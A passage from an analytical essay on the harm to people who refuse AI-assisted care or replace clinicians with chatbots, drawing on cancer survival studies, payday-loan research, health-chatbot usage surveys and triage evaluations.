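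The researchers matched 280 of these patients with 560 who had surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy or hormone therapy. The two groups were alike in cancer type, stage, age, other illnesses, insurance, race and year of diagnosis. Over a median follow-up of five and a half years, the patients who used only alternative medicine died at 2.5 times the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 2.5).

| Cancer | Alive after five years, alternative medicine alone | Alive after five years, conventional treatment | Hazard ratio |
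|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 54.7% | 78.3% | 2.50 |
| Breast | 58.1% | 86.6% | 5.68 |
| Colorectal | 32.7% | 79.4% | 4.57 |
| Lung | 19.9% | 41.3% | 2.17 |
| Prostate | 86.2% | 91.5% | 1.68 |

The difference for prostate cancer could be due to chance. Many early prostate cancers grow so slowly that patients can go years without treatment.

About 42% of breast cancer patients who used alternative medicine died within five years, compared with 13% of those who had conventional treatment, or about three times the rate. The National Cancer Institute overstates the five-year risk when it describes breast and colorectal cancer patients who chose alternative medicine as nearly five times as likely to die.

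Even so, L is very large for these patients. Suppose an AI that plans cancer treatment raised five-year survival by one percentage point among patients who accepted it, and everyone who refused it used alternative medicine alone. L would be 23.6 points, and the break-even refusal rate would be 1/(1 + 23.6), or about 4%. That rate is roughly 240 times the share of patients in the database who chose alternative medicine alone for any reason.

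### The people who make this choice

These patients were not randomly assigned to alternative medicine, so some of the gap may come from traits that affect both the choice and the outcome. This confounding can make the choice look more or less harmful than it is.

Some of the known differences make alternative medicine look safer than it is. The patients who chose it were younger, richer and better educated, and they had fewer other illnesses, all of which usually help people live longer. The database also records only the first treatment, so some patients may have gone back to a hospital later and lived longer as a result.

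Other differences could exaggerate the harm. A patient too frail to be likely to survive an operation has good reason to refuse it and a poor outlook either way. *Understanding Surgery Refusal in Patients with Colorectal Liver Metastases* found that patients who refused liver surgery had almost twice the risk of death, but notes that frailty may explain part of this. In Johnson's study, an unmeasured trait could explain the whole gap only if it more than tripled both the chance of choosing alternative medicine and the chance of dying, beyond the effects of the traits the researchers matched. So confounding probably changes the size of L without reducing it to zero.

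*Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer* (Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a larger study of the same database, covering about 2.16 million women diagnosed between 2011 and 2021. After adjustment for age, stage, income and other factors, the 273 women who used only alternative medicine died at 3.67 times the rate of women on standard treatment. The 49,713 women who had no treatment died at 3.53 times the rate of women on standard treatment.

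The two figures are nearly the same, which suggests that the healers neither helped nor harmed these women much, and that most of the damage came from losing a treatment that works. In the invented clinic, by contrast, the untrained healer was far more dangerous than no care. A cancer patient who refuses treatment and stays home may be about as badly off as one who goes to a healer, so closing down healers would do little for her. But Ayoade and colleagues suspect that many women in the untreated group used alternative medicine without telling their hospital, which would make the two groups look more alike.

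Jeitler and Cramer (2026), in *When “CAM” is not CAM*, also point out that the analysis doesn't adjust for tumour biology, such as whether the tumour responds to hormones, which affects both survival and the choice of treatment. They add that cancer stage was missing for 34% of the women who used only alternative medicine and 44% of those on standard treatment. These weaknesses also matter for the comparison with Johnson's study, since the two studies use the same database and some of the same years of data.

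A Canadian study provides more independent evidence. Joseph, Vrouwe and colleagues (2012), in *Outcome analysis of breast cancer patients who declined evidence-based treatment*, reviewed the charts of women in northern Alberta and found 185 (1.2%) who had declined standard treatment between 1980 and 2006. In their matched comparison, about 43% of the women who declined treatment were alive after five years, compared with about 82% of those who accepted it.

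The share of patients who refuse treatment is much less certain than the harm. The Alberta figure of 1.2% is far above the American figure of one in 6,000, partly because it counts everyone who declined treatment, whatever they did instead. Jeitler and Cramer cite a national survey in which 35.3% of Americans with a recent cancer diagnosis used some complementary approach, but only 2.3% used one to treat the cancer itself. Some of those 2.3% presumably had standard treatment as well.

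### Staying with the hospital but skipping part of the treatment

In a second study, published in 2018, Johnson and colleagues matched 258 patients who had at least one conventional treatment and also used alternative medicine with 1,032 who had only conventional treatment. The patients who used alternative medicine died at about twice the rate of the others (hazard ratio 2.08).

The first group had also refused much more of the standard treatment that doctors offered:

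| Treatment | Refused by patients who also used alternative medicine | Refused by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| Chemotherapy | 34.1% | 3.2% |
| Radiotherapy | 53.0% | 2.3% |
| Hormone therapy | 33.7% | 2.8% |

When the researchers took these refusals and delays into account, the hazard ratio fell to 1.39, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. So the extra deaths seem to have come mostly from refused or delayed treatment, not from the herbs or diets that patients added.

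Ayoade and colleagues found a smaller gap in breast cancer, with a hazard ratio of 1.45 for women who combined complementary medicine with standard treatment. Among women with the earliest-stage cancers, 35% of the combining group had radiotherapy, compared with 62% of the standard group, although nearly all women in both groups had surgery. Jeitler and Cramer object that the data can't separate women who skipped treatment from women who completed it and had acupuncture for the side effects. The study therefore doesn't show that complementary medicine is harmful when patients add it to full treatment.

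A hospital that introduced AI could easily miss a partial refusal, because a woman who accepts surgery but turns down radiotherapy planned by software is still its patient. Such refusals can do great harm. *Refusal of Adjuvant Therapies and Its Impact on Local Control and Survival* cites a study of 925,127 American cancer patients in which those who refused surgery died of their cancer at 2.8 times the rate of other patients, and those who declined radiotherapy at about twice the rate.

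### Untrained providers for everyday illness

Cancer is an extreme case because conventional treatment works well and delay can be fatal. For many everyday illnesses, the difference between a trained and an untrained provider may be much smaller, especially where licensed care is poor.

In 2012, Jishnu Das and colleagues published a study of medical care in India, for which they trained local people to act out the same illnesses in front of different providers, who didn't know they were being studied. In rural Madhya Pradesh, 67% of the sampled providers had no medical qualifications. Trained and untrained providers differed only slightly in how thoroughly they asked questions and examined the patient, and correct diagnoses were rare in both groups.

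A villager who refused an AI at a clinic like that and went to an untrained provider would lose little, so L would be close to zero. The AI's G might also be large there, because the existing care leaves much room for improvement. But these estimates apply only to the illnesses in the test. In *An Ambispective Community-Based Survival Study of Common Cancers in Rural Jodhpur*, a study from another part of rural India, cancer patients who sought treatment died at 0.41 times the rate of those who did not. L depends on the illness as well as the provider, so a clinic that treats both colds and tumours needs a separate estimate of L for each.

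### Expensive and illegal loans

Illegal lenders don't report to a registry, so the best evidence on the harm from borrowing is about payday lenders. Payday lenders are legal in Britain and many American states, and they lend small amounts at very high cost until the borrower's next payday.

John Gathergood and colleagues studied nearly all British payday loan applications from 2012 and 2013. Lenders scored applicants and generally approved those above a cutoff. People just above the cutoff were much more likely to get a loan than people just below it but were otherwise very similar, so comparing the two groups largely avoids the confounding that affects the cancer studies. The loans briefly eased borrowers' finances, but after six to twelve months borrowers were more likely to default on other debts and exceed their overdraft limits.

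Adair Morse found that payday loans helped after natural disasters in California. Affected places with payday lenders had fewer foreclosures than similar places without them. An expensive loan may be worth taking for a sudden emergency but not for a shortfall that returns every month.

The economists Kevin Lang and Kaiwen Leong and their co-authors collected details of about 11,000 loans from illegal lenders to more than 1,000 borrowers in Singapore. The lenders punished people who paid late, but the main cost of paying late was very high compound interest. When the government cracked down on illegal lending, interest rates rose and loans became smaller. A government that responds to displacement by pursuing unlicensed lenders may therefore raise L for the people who still borrow from them. The study doesn't compare these borrowers with similar people who borrowed legally, so it can't be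 used to estimate L.

In 2015 Britain's financial regulator capped the cost of payday loans, and lenders turned more applicants away. Two years later the regulator reported no evidence that the people turned away were more likely to use illegal lenders, and 63% of them thought they were better off without the loan. The finding isn't conclusive, because people may not admit in a survey that they owe money to a criminal. These applicants were also rejected by lenders, unlike people who refuse AI services. But the result is a reason not to assume that everybody who loses access to a regulated service ends up with the worst available alternative.

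### Why people leave regulated care

Patients who turn down cancer treatment usually give reasons unrelated to technology. The 2008 review *Declining conventional cancer treatment and using complementary and alternative medicine* emphasises fear of side effects, a strong wish to stay in control of decisions, and belief in holistic healing. Ayoade and colleagues add religious beliefs and distrust of the healthcare system. They also note that the use of alternative approaches has grown faster among ethnic minorities and people who have trouble getting conventional treatment.

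These reasons seem to come from two groups of people. Some can afford a hospital but choose not to use one, like the relatively wealthy and educated patients in Johnson's first study. Others would use a hospital if it were cheaper, closer or quicker. A clinic that keeps a nurse might retain many of the second group but probably few of the first.

Being treated badly in the past can also push people away or keep them from saying they use an alternative. Jeffrey White, who directed the National Cancer Institute's office for alternative medicine, said many patients hide their use of it because doctors have dismissed them or they expect doctors to. A doctor who doesn't know a patient is about to stop chemotherapy can't persuade her to continue.

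Trust in physicians and hospitals was falling before AI became common in clinics. The physician Oni Blackstock cites a survey of more than 443,000 American adults in which it fell from 72% in 2020 to 40% in 2024. She attributes part of the fall to how institutions responded to the pandemic. She also argues that hospitals and insurers are making the problem worse by rushing to adopt AI, but this is her opinion, not a survey finding.

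None of these studies identifies AI as a reason for leaving regulated care. Most could not have, because the patients made their choices before hospitals used much AI or before chatbots existed. More recent experiments have tested whether people would be less willing to see a doctor who uses AI, but they mostly measure intentions rather than whether people actually seek care, according to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*.

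So the large values of L come from people who rejected conventional medicine itself. Someone who rejects only AI might accept surgery and radiotherapy at another hospital, and her L would then be close to zero. The cancer studies are better evidence of the effects of refusing treatment than of refusing AI.

### Chatbots instead of clinicians

People can also move in the opposite direction, from a human clinician to an AI that isn't licensed to practise medicine. Three American surveys measured how many people ask chatbots about their health. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey from late 2025. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, ran a poll in February and March. The third survey is the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, from June.

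| Survey | Adults who use AI for health information | What the survey found about seeing a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | 25% | 14% of recent users skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them |
| KFF | 32% in the past year | 58% of those who asked about physical health later followed up with a clinician, as did 42% of those who asked about mental health |
| Pew Research Center | 34% | 15% of all adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor |

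The surveys asked different questions, so the rise from 25% to 34% may not be a real trend.

Gallup's figure comes closest to measuring displacement because the question, given in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, asked about visits that people would have made if the AI's advice hadn't put them off. KFF measured whether people followed up, which is weaker evidence because someone who asks a chatbot about stretching exercises may never have planned to see a doctor.

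Gallup projects that 14 million adults skipped a visit, which doesn't fit the other published figures. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that just over 66 million adults, about a quarter, had ever used AI for health information, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Gallup may have used a broader definition of recent users for its projection, since it put the question to 2,407 of its 5,660 respondents, well over a quarter. A range of 9 to 14 million, or roughly 3% to 5% of adults, seems safer.

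Skipping a visit isn't always harmful. Some people will have correctly learned that their rash would go away, and 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But 11% said it had given them advice they thought was unsafe, and people may not recognise unsafe advice.

People's reasons for using AI resemble the reasons people leave regulated care. In Gallup's survey, 27% of recent users said they used AI because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, 21% because they didn't have time to make an appointment, 21% because they had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider, and 18% because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Among those with household incomes below $24,000, 32% used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

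For people who couldn't pay, the realistic alternative to the chatbot was often no care, so in the break-even calculation they are closer to newcomers than to patients who gave up a doctor. They also go to places other than chatbots for advice. In a later KFF poll, 17% of people who used social media for health advice said that cost or the lack of a regular provider was a major reason, about the same share as among AI users. Some of this movement would probably have happened without AI.

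### How well people do with a chatbot's advice

In the Oxford experiment, people did much worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, also told a control group to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. All participants had to name the conditions that might explain a set of symptoms and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

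Chatbot users did no better than the control group, which had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups were about equally good at choosing how to respond, with about 43% of answers correct overall, compared with 20% for guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants included one in at most about a third of their final answers. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message left out important symptoms.

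The experiment compares a chatbot with a search engine. It suggests that someone who would otherwise have searched the web loses little by asking a chatbot, but it doesn't measure the harm to someone who would otherwise have seen a clinician, which is the L that matters for skipped visits. Participants also knew they weren't ill.

The models in the experiment (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now more than two years old, and tests of newer products have produced conflicting results. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to advise people how urgently to see a clinician, and an early test found that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) challenges that figure. It tested five leading models on the same kind of case, both in the early test's rigid format and in the sort of message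 a patient would write, and concluded that the format affected the results. It doesn't claim that natural conversation fixes the problem.

Other tests found chatbots too cautious. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots recognised most psychiatric emergencies but often recommended more urgent care than necessary. However, an AI wrote the patients' messages, and it may have left out less than real patients do. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British comparison, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies to the emergency department, while the health service's online symptom checker referred one to a phone call with a nurse. Five cases are too few to rank the tools, but a chatbot that sends too many people to hospital would lead few people to skip a visit they needed.

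The largest recent randomised study tested chatbots as preparation for a doctor's visit, not as a replacement for one. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots in Google's health app, two of which led users through structured steps. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated all three similarly safe, and users of the structured ones more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The study had no group without a chatbot and didn't measure participants' health. Most people seem to use chatbots in addition to seeing a provider, since 84% of the recent users in Gallup's survey had still seen one.

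### Comparing the two flows

Far more people appear to be leaving clinicians for chatbots than leaving them to avoid AI. In live services, about 0.2% of Swedish women and 0.5% of Scottish women opted out of AI in breast screening, and nearly all of them kept the same service with human readers. If 0.5% of American adults, about 1.3 million people, refused AI somewhere in their care in a year, and a tenth of them went to something worse, that would be 130,000 people, compared with the 9 to 14 million who skipped a visit in a single month.

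The one-tenth figure is invented, and the opt-out rates leave out anyone who stayed at home. The two groups could also suffer very different harms. The average loss among the 130,000 refusers would have to be about 70 times the average among the 9 million people who skipped a visit for the two totals to be equal. That is possible if the refusers have cancer and most of the skipped visits were for colds.

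Some people may belong to both groups. Pew found that 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health reasons, compared with 60% of those who were more excited.

Gallup already asks people whether they skipped a visit to a provider because of what an AI told them. It could fill the gap in the data by also asking whether they skipped one because the provider used AI, and where they went instead.
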